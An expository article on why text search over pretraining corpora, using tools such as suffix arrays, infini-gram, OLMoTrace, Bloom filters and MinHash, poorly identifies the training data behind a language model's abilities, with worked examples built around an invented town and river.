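# Limits of text search for finding the pretraining data behind a language model's abilities

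## Pretraining corpora, text search and three meanings of "relevant"

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the pretraining stage, its developer adjusts a neural network until it is good at predicting each next piece of text in a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. Much of what the model can do comes from that corpus, so researchers who find an unexpected ability often look there for its origin. They usually use text search, which means taking a phrase from a test question or the model's answer and looking for training documents that contain it.

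When such a search finds nothing, people conclude that the model had not seen the answer but generalised, applying patterns it had picked up from many texts. When the search finds a match, they conclude that the model memorised, meaning that it either reproduced its training text or depended on that particular item.

Researchers have treated failed text searches as evidence against memorisation since at least *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of these additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. They also searched for 2,000 subtractions and found 2. They inferred that the model could have memorised only a trivial fraction of its correct answers. GPT-3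 also often failed to carry a 1, which they took as further evidence because it looks more like a calculation error than a gap in a memorised table.

Google's developers argued similarly for Minerva, a model for mathematics, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). They took the 100 correctly solved test problems on which the model's repeated answers agreed most, since they expected memorised problems to show such agreement. They measured how much wording each problem shared with 500-character chunks of their mathematical web pages and read the 250 closest documents. None contained the test questions, and the developers concluded that the problems had never entered the training data, although some do exist on the web. They also tested the model on twenty problems with altered wording or numbers, so their argument did not depend on the search alone.

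In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow the rules of invented languages. They searched eight large corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, a few times and in unrelated contexts. They judged it "implausible" that any model had succeeded by direct recall, but acknowledged that such checks cannot prove a model never encountered the rules.

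The inference from a search hit is usually less explicit. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. In one demonstration, a model solves a competition problem, and the tool finds in its training data the exact line that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, including the result, 210. Liu and colleagues present this as help in understanding how models learned to do arithmetic, but they also warn readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of models, omits that warning and describes the same tool as "enabling identification and attribution of memorised content".

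### The corpus and who can search it

Before training, software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In GPT-3's encoding, a token averages about 0.7 words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens or words. For example, the sentence "Velmora lies on the river Tesk", about a fictional town and river, contains four 3-grams of words: "Velmora lies on", "lies on the", "on the river" and "the river Tesk". Many checks for overlap between a test and a corpus count the n-grams that the two share.

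OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu and colleagues count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of its largest version, or about a thousand words per document. Over 99% of the tokens are from pretraining. The rest are from later, smaller stages, in which developers refine the model with selected material and teach it to answer users. The line about 210 came from one of these later stages, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone could have missed it.

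Anyone can search OLMo 2's corpus because the institute publishes it, but most developers of leading models keep theirs private. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) connects this secrecy with competition and notes that OpenAI and Google disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the training data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Published corpora can also be hard to search. The search function of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open datasets, fails on a dataset of a dozen terabytes, so somebody has to build a special index first (*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, 2025).

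Researchers who study a closed model therefore search a substitute corpus. Open corpora such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb are plausible substitutes because most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But a substitute can lack pages that the real corpus has. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) examines whether texts from reading experiments had leaked into training data. It uses an open attempt to rebuild GPT-2's undisclosed corpus, and notes that the true counts may differ. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight corpora for their invented languages, including OLMo's corpus but not GPT-4o's, which OpenAI has never released. Their failure to find a match is therefore better evidence about OLMo than about GPT-4o.

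Even with full access to the training text, a searcher would have to define what counts as a match. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who believes that a developer trained a model on his article, goes to court and receives all 10 trillion tokens of training text. Searching for the article's exact words could miss versions that are paraphrased, capitalized differently or written in Chinese, yet the common definitions of membership in a training set rely on shared n-grams.

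### How a search picks documents

An exact search returns only the places where the query occurs character for character or token for token. A search for "Velmora lies on the river Tesk" misses a page containing "Velmora lies on the River Tesk" unless the software ignores capitalization.

Lexical retrieval is more lenient. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, regardless of word order. The standard formula is BM25, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe as a "bag-of-words" method. Each query word found in a document adds to its score, and rare words add more than common ones. In the simplest form, a word's weight is the logarithm of *N*/*d*, where *N* is the number of documents in the corpus and *d* is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, a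 name found in 3,200 of them has a weight of about 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million). A word found in 32 million has a weight of 4.6, and "the", which occurs nearly everywhere, has a weight close to zero. BM25 also adds less to the score for each repetition of a word and corrects for length, so that long documents don't rank higher just because they contain more words.

Embedding search does without shared words altogether. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The search then ranks documents by how close their vectors lie to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

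$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A sentence and a good paraphrase of it should score high, but two sentences on the same topic may also score high even if they contradict each other.

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search returns, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. If a corpus holds 40 relevant documents and a search returns 10 documents, 8 of them relevant, the search has 80% precision and 20% recall. Anyone can estimate precision by reading the results. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on relevant documents that the search did not return, and nobody has a full list of those for a corpus of billions of documents. Yet recall determines whether an empty search is good evidence that the corpus has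 no relevant documents. A search that finds only one relevant document in five can easily return nothing even when relevant documents exist.

### What makes a document relevant

Neither figure is meaningful without a definition of "relevant", and research on training data uses the word in at least three senses. A document may be relevant because it contains the string, because it states or entails the claim in the model's answer (factual support), or because the model's output would change if the developer trained the model without it (training influence).

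Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, formally define all three meanings. Their exact-match test returns 1 if a stretch of the output occurs word for word in the source and 0 otherwise. Their entailment test checks whether the claim follows from the source. For influence, they compare the actual model with a counterfactual one trained on the same data minus the source. They measure the change in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer) and whether the answer itself changes.

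The invented town shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a model, given the words "Velmora lies on the river", continues with "Tesk" and assigns that word a probability of 0.61. Its corpus includes three documents:

- A school quiz prints "Velmora lies on the river Tesk" under the heading "True or false?" and gives no answers.
- An angling guide recommends the trout in the Tesk where it flows beneath the town walls of Velmora. A dozen other pages make the location equally clear in their own words.
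- An old railway timetable prints "Velmora" next to a station called "Tesk Junction" several hundred times. It has nothing about where either place lies.

Now suppose that the developer could retrain the model three times, each time leaving out one document.

| Document left out | Contains the sentence | Supports the claim | Probability of "Tesk" after retraining | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
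| School quiz | Yes | No | 0.60 | Tesk |
| Angling guide | No | Yes | 0.61 | Tesk |
| Railway timetable | No | No | 0.38 | Orn, a neighbouring river |

The quiz contains the string but doesn't support the claim. It has a slight influence, since removing it raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.51, but the answer stays the same. The guide supports the claim, but removing it doesn't change the answer because other pages also support the claim. Removing all thirteen such pages together might well change the answer, so a document's influence depends on what else stays in the corpus. The timetable neither contains the sentence nor supports it, but the answer depends on the timetable because it repeatedly links the two names.

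An exact search for the sentence returns only the quiz. That search has perfect recall if "relevant" means containing the string, but zero recall if it means supporting the claim or changing the answer. BM25 might rank the timetable high because of its two rare names, but a person checking the results would probably discard it as noise.

Exact match and support depend only on the source and the output. As Worledge and colleagues note, a source that backs a claim backs it whichever model produced the claim. Influence depends on the particular model and its training. Worledge and colleagues count exact match as a form of corroboration, one way a source can back an output, but the quiz is a reason to separate exact match from support. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* gives another reason in a hypothetical example: if a model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy",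 the matching training document may use those words about somebody else. For memorisation, Worledge and colleagues suggest requiring a source that both matches the output exactly and is highly influential.

Researchers use "attribution" in conflicting ways. Chang and colleagues reserve it for finding passages that entail a fact and use "influence" for passages that affect the prediction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change the output, which Chang and colleagues call influence. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces a method for estimating influence, uses both ideas in one task. It defines fact tracing as the search for training examples that *cause* a model to produce a fact, but scores methods by whether they retrieve texts that *express* the fact, so the railway timetable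 would count as a mistake.

Researchers can also use similarity as an acknowledged substitute for influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose vectors lie nearest to the model's output, because the standard estimate of influence requires too much computation at that scale. The paper describes the result as a proxy rather than a causal account. This compromise is reasonable if similarity tracks influence, which has to be checked.

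The two inferences therefore depend on several factual questions. How much of the text that could have taught a model an ability does a search for particular words miss, and how much of that text would a search by meaning find? If developers remove the matching documents and retrain the model, does it lose the ability? Do models do better on questions with more matches because of the matches, or because those questions concern common subjects that the whole corpus covers well? Do the documents that share a model's words, or support its claims, tend to be the ones that changed its output?

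## How exact search over trillions of tokens works

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every query would take too long, so exact-search tools index the corpus once, in advance. Many use a suffix array, a sorted list that lets a computer find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

### A suffix array of ten tokens

Take a corpus of ten tokens, each a whole word: "the river Tesk and the river Orn meet the sea". A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text, so this corpus has ten suffixes. In alphabetical order, ignoring capitals, they are:

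| Row | Starts at token | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the river Orn meet the sea |
| 2 | 8 | meet the sea |
| 3 | 7 | Orn meet the sea |
| 4 | 6 | river Orn meet the sea |
| 5 | 2 | river Tesk and the river Orn meet the sea |
| 6 | 10 | sea |
| 7 | 3 | Tesk and the river Orn meet the sea |
| 8 | 5 | the river Orn meet the sea |
| 9 | 1 | the river Tesk and the river Orn meet the sea |
| 10 | 9 | the sea |

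The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 8, 7, 6, 2, 10, 3, 5, 1, 9. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes, because each number gives the position in the corpus where it can start reading one.

Each occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To find "the river", the computer starts in the middle, at row 5. "River Tesk" comes before "the river" in the alphabet, so any match must be further down. Row 8 begins with "the river" and row 7 doesn't, so row 8 is the first match. A similar search finds the last match at row 9. The matching segment is two rows long, so the phrase occurs twice, and the numbers in those rows show that it starts at tokens 5 and 1. The computer needs only the first and last matching rows to get the count, so counting a phrase with a million occurrences takes no longer than counting one with two.

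This procedure is called binary search. Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. Ten rows need at most four comparisons to find one end of the segment, and 4.6 trillion rows need about 42.

### Infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four open corpora with a total of five trillion tokens. The older approach was to make a table of every n-gram and its count. Liu and colleagues estimate that for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes. Such a table also couldn't answer queries longer than five tokens. A suffix array accepts queries of any length, and they tested it with queries of up to 1,000 tokens.

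The index uses seven bytes per token: two for the token's number in the vocabulary and five for the pointer in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. It is too large for working memory, so it stays on disk. The developers also split large corpora into parts called shards, build a suffix array for each and add up the counts. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A separate file records where each document begins, so the tool can find the document that contains a match. Users can also combine phrases with AND and OR.

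Liu, Min and colleagues also used the index to measure how much of a new text already exists in a corpus. They took human-written documents from the test set of the Pile, an open corpus, and removed training documents that overlapped heavily with them. At each token of a test document, they looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurred anywhere in the remaining 360 billion tokens. The median length was six tokens, so a match that long is ordinary even in text that nobody copied. They then predicted each next token from what had followed the longest match in the corpus, and the prediction matched the human writer's token 47% of the time. The method worked well for common phrases and the later parts of names, but poorly for recalling facts.

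An empty result from infini-gram shows that the exact sequence of tokens is absent from the indexed text. However, the query must be split into tokens the same way as the corpus, and a difference in spacing or capitals can change the split.

### The FM-index

Pointers take up most of the space in infini-gram's index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saves space with an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. The FM-index stores only a sample of the pointers and can recover the others when needed.

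An FM-index works on single characters (strictly speaking, bytes). For the word "banana", with "#" as an end marker that sorts before every letter, the sorted suffixes are:

| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | a |
| 2 | a# | n |
| 3 | ana# | n |
| 4 | anana# | b |
| 5 | banana# | # (start of the word) |
| 6 | na# | a |
| 7 | nana# | a |

The index stores the right-hand column, "annb#aa", in compressed form, with shorter codes for more frequent characters. This column is enough to rebuild the original word, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of the text.

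A search runs backwards through the query. To count "ana", the computer starts with the last letter and finds that rows 2 to 4 begin with "a". The right-hand column shows that the characters before those rows are "n", "n" and "b", so "na" occurs twice. Each "n" in that column corresponds to a row that starts with "n", in the same order, so the rows that begin with "na" are 6 and 7. Both have an "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice.

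Infini-gram mini uses pointers to find where a match lies in the corpus, but it keeps only one in 32. If the match's pointer is missing, the program steps back through the text one character at a time until it reaches a character that has one, then adds the number of steps to the position that pointer gives.

The resulting index is 44% of the size of the corpus, or about 7% of the size of a canonical suffix array index, which has a pointer for every byte of text and takes about six times as much space as the corpus. Infini-gram takes less space than the canonical index because it has a pointer only for every token. Elazar and colleagues put RedPajama's text at 5.6 terabytes, so an FM-index of it would take about 2.5 terabytes, a quarter of infini-gram's 10.

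With this method, Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. However, the index is slow to use. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-byte query in DCLM takes about 25 seconds, and rebuilding 3,000 bytes of a document takes up to 4.5 seconds. Searching for documents that contain two given phrases is impractical, although the original infini-gram does it efficiently. Matching is case-sensitive, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss text with minor differences.

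### Inverted indexes and compact sketches

What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD), a platform that Elazar and colleagues built, uses an inverted index, which lists the documents and positions where each word appears, much like the index at the back of a book. For the ten-token corpus, the entry for "river" would list document 1, positions 2 and 6. To find the phrase "river Tesk", the software takes the documents listed under both words and checks whether the positions are adjacent.

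A search can also skip the adjacency check, which makes this index convenient for finding documents that contain several things in any order. Elazar and colleagues used it to look for test questions that combine two or more texts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They counted a question as contaminated if all its texts occurred in one document, in any order and with any text between them. But each text had to match exactly, so a version with a few changed words would not count. According to Xu and colleagues, such an index takes about twice as much space as the corpus. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index for FineWeb, which can be searched with lists of hundreds or thousands of terms, such as misinformation keywords, and returns the text around each match.

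WIMBD also has a counting tool that reads through the whole corpus. A table of all its 10-grams wouldn't fit in memory, so the tool converts each one into a short number, called a hash, and counts the hashes. Two different 10-grams occasionally get the same hash, which makes the count too high. Elazar and colleagues also hashed whole documents and found that about half of RedPajama's documents were exact duplicates. A phrase that occurs 200 times may therefore come from far fewer independent texts.

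*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a record of a corpus that is small enough to share and can be used to check whether a text occurs in the corpus. The record is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a text, the software calculates several positions in the row from the text and sets the bits there to 1. To check a text, it calculates the positions the same way and reads those bits. If any bit is 0, the filter doesn't contain the text. If all are 1, it probably does, although other texts may have set those bits by chance. For the Pile, the filter takes 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus, and the paper reports about 7 false matches per 10,000 checks. Because the filter stores no readable text, a company could publish one for a private corpus, but the filter also can't show where a match came from.

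Much of the saving comes from storing only n-grams that don't overlap, and this causes misses. Suppose the n-grams are four letters long and the corpus is "ABCDEFGHIJKL". The filter stores "ABCD", "EFGH" and "IJKL". A search for "CDEF" finds nothing, even though the corpus contains it, because the string spans two stored n-grams. A search for "CDEFGHI" succeeds because it contains all of "EFGH". A query must be at least 2*n* − 1 characters long to be sure of containing a complete stored n-gram.

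Marone and Van Durme chose *n* = 50 characters because runs of that length are distinctive: in a large part of the Pile, only about 1.6% of them occurred more than once, compared with 79% of 10-character runs. The guarantee therefore starts at 99 characters. The filter would miss 78% of 60-character sentences that occur once in the corpus, because they contain no complete stored piece. "Velmora lies on the river Tesk" has only 30 characters, so it is too short to ever match. On longer texts, the method perfectly distinguished Pile passages from *New York Times* articles written after the Pile was made, taking 0.015 seconds per passage.

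### From a model's answer to its documents

All these tools need someone to supply a query. A model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens and rarely occurs whole in the corpus, so a researcher tracing it must choose which phrases to look up. OLMoTrace, which uses infini-gram's index, chooses them automatically. Liu and colleagues focus on verbatim matches because they consider these the "most direct connection" between a model's output and its training data, and because influence functions, a standard way of estimating training influence, require too much computation for trillions of tokens. They use the heuristic that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it.

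OLMoTrace first looks for every maximal span, a stretch of the model's answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer stretch that does. A span can't contain a full stop or line break except at its end, and it can't begin or end partway through a word.

The average answer in the developers' test had 458 tokens, which makes about 105,000 possible spans. OLMoTrace avoids checking them all by running one FIND query, infini-gram's basic lookup, for each suffix of the answer. Suppose a model trained on the ten-token corpus writes "We followed the river Tesk north". The suffix "the river Tesk north" doesn't occur in the corpus, but binary search still ends where it would belong in the sorted list, between rows 9 and 10. Row 9 shares the query's first three tokens, and row 10 shares only "the". Rows that share more opening tokens with the query sort closer to it,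 so no other row can share more than three. OLMoTrace therefore only has to compare the query with these two rows to find the longest match from this starting point, "the river Tesk". If the index has several shards, OLMoTrace repeats the search in each and takes the longest result. The next suffix of the answer gives "river Tesk", which OLMoTrace discards because it lies inside the span already found.

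This step misses any document that makes the same point in different words, such as the angling guide that places Velmora on the Tesk. It also misses documents that match slightly less of the answer. If one document contains nine consecutive words of the answer and a hundred others contain only the first eight, OLMoTrace retrieves only the document with nine, unless the others also match another part of the answer.

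**Step 2: keep the unusual spans.** Most answers contain many short matches, so OLMoTrace keeps only

$$K=\lceil 0.05\times L\rceil$$

spans, where *L* is the length of the answer in tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23. To choose them, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span, as shares of all the tokens in the training data, and keeps the spans with the lowest products. Liu and colleagues call this product the span unigram probability. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, "river" 0.01% and "Tesk" one in a billion, "the river Tesk" scores 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The phrase "at the end of the" is longer, but if "at", "end" and "of" each make up about 1% of tokens, it scores 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and ranks lower. A document that explains something in plain, common words can drop out here even if it matches the answer exactly.

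**Step 3: retrieve documents.** For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to 10 snippets of training text. Most maximal spans occur no more than 10 times. When a span occurs more often, OLMoTrace picks 10 occurrences at random, so if 500 documents contain the span, each has a 2% chance of being picked. Steps 2 and 3 together limit the average answer to 230 snippets from a corpus of 3.2 billion documents.

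In step 4, OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans into one highlighted passage and combines snippets from the same document. This loses no documents, but it can mislead readers. If the overlapping spans come from different documents, no document contains the whole highlighted passage, because step 1 would otherwise have found it as a single span.

In step 5, OLMoTrace ranks the retrieved documents by BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query, and colours them to show high, medium or low relevance. It doesn't remove any documents in this step, but those that share few words with the question and answer end up low on the list, where a user may never read them.

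Liu and colleagues write that commercial search engines may drop results, whereas OLMoTrace "faithfully retrieves all matches" in the training data. The underlying index can do this, but because of the limits in steps 2 and 3, users see only some of the matches. A document's absence from OLMoTrace's results is therefore weaker evidence than a zero count from infini-gram for a phrase the researcher chose.

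### Speed and relevance tests

Steps 1 to 3 took 4.46 seconds on average when the developers timed them on 98 conversations from their own staff's use of OLMo models. Most of that time is spent reading from disk, because with 12 shards, each token of the answer needs about 960 disk reads.

They also had the top five documents for each conversation rated for relevance, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). A human expert rated the results of an early version, and GPT-4o then rated the same results. The two mostly agreed on which documents were more relevant, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order. The developers used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the settings.

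| Version and rater | Average score, first document | Average score, top five | Share of top five scoring 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 55.1% |

The early version ignored any span that occurred more than 10 times in the training data. The developers dropped this rule because many documents have more than 10 copies, so it made the results incomplete. They also switched from ranking spans by length to ranking them by span unigram probability, which raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%. Comparing more of each document with the conversation and adding the user's question to the BM25 query brought further gains.

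The improvement is modest, and it rests on GPT-4o's ratings, since no human rated the final version. GPT-4o still judged 45% of the top five documents to be off topic, too broad or too uninformative. The ratings also measure only the precision of what OLMoTrace displays, not its recall.

The ratings also don't test the heuristic behind the tool. A document can score 3 for being on the right topic even if it contradicts the answer or had no effect on the model. Liu and colleagues warn against causal readings and also tell users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence for the output. They suggest using OLMoTrace for fact-checking by opening the matching document, reading the words in context and judging whether the source is reliable.

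## Why a search string misses text that says the same thing

Anyone who searches a corpus for the origin of a claim has to decide how many words to put in the query. A short string matches many unrelated passages, but a long one misses any document whose wording differs at all.

### Query length

A simple model shows how quickly accidental matches disappear as a query grows. Suppose that every token in the corpus is an independent random draw, and that each token of the query has the same probability *p* of turning up at any given position. The expected number of accidental matches for a query of *n* tokens is then

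$$E = N p^{n}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the corpus. For OLMo 2, *N* is 4.6 trillion. If *p* is 0.01, which is about right for a very common word, a query of five tokens has about 460 accidental matches and a query of eight has about 0.0005. With rarer words (*p* = 0.0001), three tokens still produce about five accidental matches, but four produce only 0.0005.

These figures are illustrative, because people don't choose words at random. With plausible word frequencies, a model that draws words at random predicts "at the end of the" about once in 400 million tokens, or roughly once in three thousand novels. A real novel is likely to use it several times. The same five words in a scrambled order have the same predicted count but hardly ever occur.

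Long strings also repeat because people copy text. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) made a sorted list of every 12-token run in FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the random model, a 12-token run would almost never repeat, but storing repeated runs compactly shrank the list from 40.0 to 5.6 terabytes. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a method that removes repeated passages from training data and ignores any match shorter than 50 tokens, a length its developers chose by experiment to avoid false positives. Ruling out coincidence in real text can therefore take a much longer string than the formula suggests, and each added word is another place where the corpus may differ from the search string.

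### Number of wordings

Take the sentence "The old town of Velmora stands beside the Tesk". A writer could replace "old" with "ancient" or "historic", "town" with "borough" or "settlement", "stands" with "lies" or "sits", and "beside" with "on" or "by". That makes three choices in each of four places. The writer could also turn the sentence round: "Beside the Tesk stands the old town of Velmora". The number of forms is

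$$3^4 \times 2 = 162$$

and an exact query for the whole sentence covers one of them. With eight such words, there would be 13,122 forms. Shortening the query to "town of Velmora" covers 54 of the 162. Asking for documents that contain both "Velmora" and "Tesk" covers them all, but also returns the railway timetable.

Writers don't use all the forms equally often, so the share of relevant text that a query finds depends on which form the searcher happens to pick. Yoneda and colleagues' results for one three-word phrase in FineWeb-Edu show how much this matters:

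| Phrase | Occurrences | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 838 | 0.7% |
| olympics gold medallist | 456 | 0.4% |
| olympic gold medalist | 95,816 | 80.1% |
| olympic gold medallist | 22,506 | 18.8% |

A searcher who typed the first phrase would get 838 hits and might well think the search had worked.

### Causes of mismatch

Software can remove superficial differences between a query and a relevant document by normalisation, which means converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them, but this does not remove more substantial differences.

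| Cause | Query | Text in the corpus | Can normalisation repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing and tokenisation | the river Tesk | The River Tesk | Yes |
| Web extraction | beneath the town walls | be- neath the town walls | Often |
| Markup and mathematical notation | 1/2 | `\frac{1}{2}` | For notations that the programmer foresaw |
| Paraphrase | Velmora lies on the river Tesk | Anglers can fish the Tesk from Velmora's walls | No |
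| Translation | Velmora lies on the river Tesk | Velmora liegt am Fluss Tesk | No |
| Facts spread over documents | Velmora lies on the river Tesk | One page: "The Tesk runs under Gant Bridge". Another: "Gant Bridge is in the middle of Velmora" | No |
| Procedures shown on other numbers or names | The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11 | The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19 | Only by leaving the numbers out |

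Capitalisation and tokenisation alone can account for many empty results. Yoneda and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 400 English search phrases, most of them five tokens or shorter, and searched for them in FineWeb-Edu. Infini-gram, which is sensitive to capitals and to whether a token begins a word, returned no matches for 12.3% of the phrases. The team's own exact search, which ignores both, returned none for 5.8%. These rates count only phrases with no match at all, so they leave out phrases that matched some documents but missed others.

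Normalisation can create false matches. Ignoring case makes "Polish" match "polish". Stripping markup from 2¹⁰ leaves "210", which also matches text giving the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The software also has to normalise the corpus before building the index, so someone using another group's index has to search for each variant separately.

Web extraction changes text before it is indexed. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) lists several steps that can alter a document: pulling the text out of a page or a scanned image, removing menus and other boilerplate, splitting the document into pieces, and standardising characters such as quotation marks and dashes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish writing, notes that a clean transcription of a work shares few runs of tokens with a machine-read scan of an edition in period spelling. Extraction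 can also delete text. A program designed for newspaper articles may keep one post from a forum thread and drop the replies, so a search for a reply correctly finds nothing even though the page is still on the web.

Mathematical notation adds more ways to write the same thing. When OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the addition problems used to test it, the search covered two ways of writing a sum, so it would have missed a sum set out in columns. A search program can be set up to treat C(10,4) and `\binom{10}{4}` as equivalent, but that won't help it find a page about picking four players from a squad of ten.

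Some string would find any given paraphrase or translation, but the searcher would have to guess the words. Grammar makes this harder in some languages. A Latin transitive verb, for example, can have more than 100 finite forms, according to Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *SoftMatcha*. Guessing doesn't help when a fact is split between two pages, because no document states all of it. The searcher could look for "Gant Bridge", but only after learning elsewhere that the bridge connects the town with the river.

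Finding the source of a procedure is a different problem, because the relevant document may not contain the fact at all. The question about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 comes from MATH, a set of competition problems. Yoneda and colleagues found the version with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19 in FineWeb-Edu, immediately followed by its solution. In both problems, adding the sum and the difference and halving the result gives the larger number, 18 in the first and 79 in the second. A model could learn the method from that page and apply it to the test question. A query without the numbers ("The sum of two numbers is") would find the page, but it would miss one that teaches the same method with the ages of two brothers. Influence methods do pick out some procedural documents of this kind.

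### Near-duplicate search with MinHash

Developers who clean training data need to find documents that are almost the same, and their standard tool, MinHash, tolerates small changes. It cuts each text into short overlapping runs called shingles. The similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in either, known as the Jaccard similarity:

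$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A 100-word passage contains 96 shingles of five words. Changing a word in the middle alters the five shingles that include it. The old and new versions then share 91 shingles out of 101, so *J* is 0.90.

Comparing full lists of shingles would take too long for billions of documents. MinHash instead uses a hash function to give every shingle an effectively random number, and keeps only the lowest number in each text. Each distinct shingle across the two texts is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two texts have the same minimum only if the shingle with the lowest number occurs in both, which happens with probability *J*. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions and estimates *J* as the share of minima that match.

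To avoid comparing every pair of documents, the program divides these minima into bands and looks only at pairs that agree on a whole band. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes the preparation of multilingual training data, uses shingles of five characters and 112 hash functions in 14 bands of eight. If two documents agree on all eight numbers in at least one band, the program checks their estimated similarity and treats them as near-duplicates if it is above 0.8. With *b* bands of *r* numbers, the probability that a pair gets this check is

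$$1-(1-J^{r})^{b}$$

The pipeline in *Wieszcz-XIX* uses five-word shingles and eight bands of eight. For a 100-word passage with no repeated shingles, and with the changed words well apart, the formula gives:

| Words changed | Jaccard similarity | Chance that the program compares the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.32 | less than 0.1% |

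A reader would immediately recognise a passage with one word in ten changed, but MinHash with these settings would almost never find it. Short texts are even harder to match. "Velmora lies on the river Tesk" has only two five-word shingles, and replacing "lies" with "stands" changes both.

MinHash also compares whole documents, so it misses a passage copied inside a longer page. If a 1,000-word page includes an exact copy of a 100-word passage, the two share at most 96 of 996 shingles and *J* is about 0.1. For the Polish corpus, 2,944 sampled documents were tested for this kind of overlap after near-duplicates had been removed. About 6% had at least half their content in the training text.

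Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, adapted MinHash to search inside documents. They compare sets of single tokens and consider every run above a minimum length, since very short near-duplicates are mostly noise. A text of 1,000 tokens has 452,676 runs of at least 50 tokens, too many to store separately. But every run that includes the token with the lowest number in the text has the same minimum, so one record can stand for all of them. The program then splits the text at that token and repeats the process on each side. For a text of *n* distinct tokens and a minimum length of *t*, this takes on average

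$$2\,\frac{n+1}{t+1}-1$$

records per hash function, or about 38 in this example.

Peng and colleagues searched OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, for 100 passages of GPT-2's output. They found no exact duplicates, but an average of 13 near-duplicates per passage at a similarity of 0.7. They also split the output of GPT-Neo-1.3B, which was trained on the Pile, into 32-token pieces. About 2.3% of the pieces had a match in the Pile at a similarity of 1.0, and 4.8% at 0.8. For runs of at least 100 tokens, the search index takes about 100 gigabytes per hash function, so 32 functions need roughly 3.2 terabytes, four times the size of the Pile.

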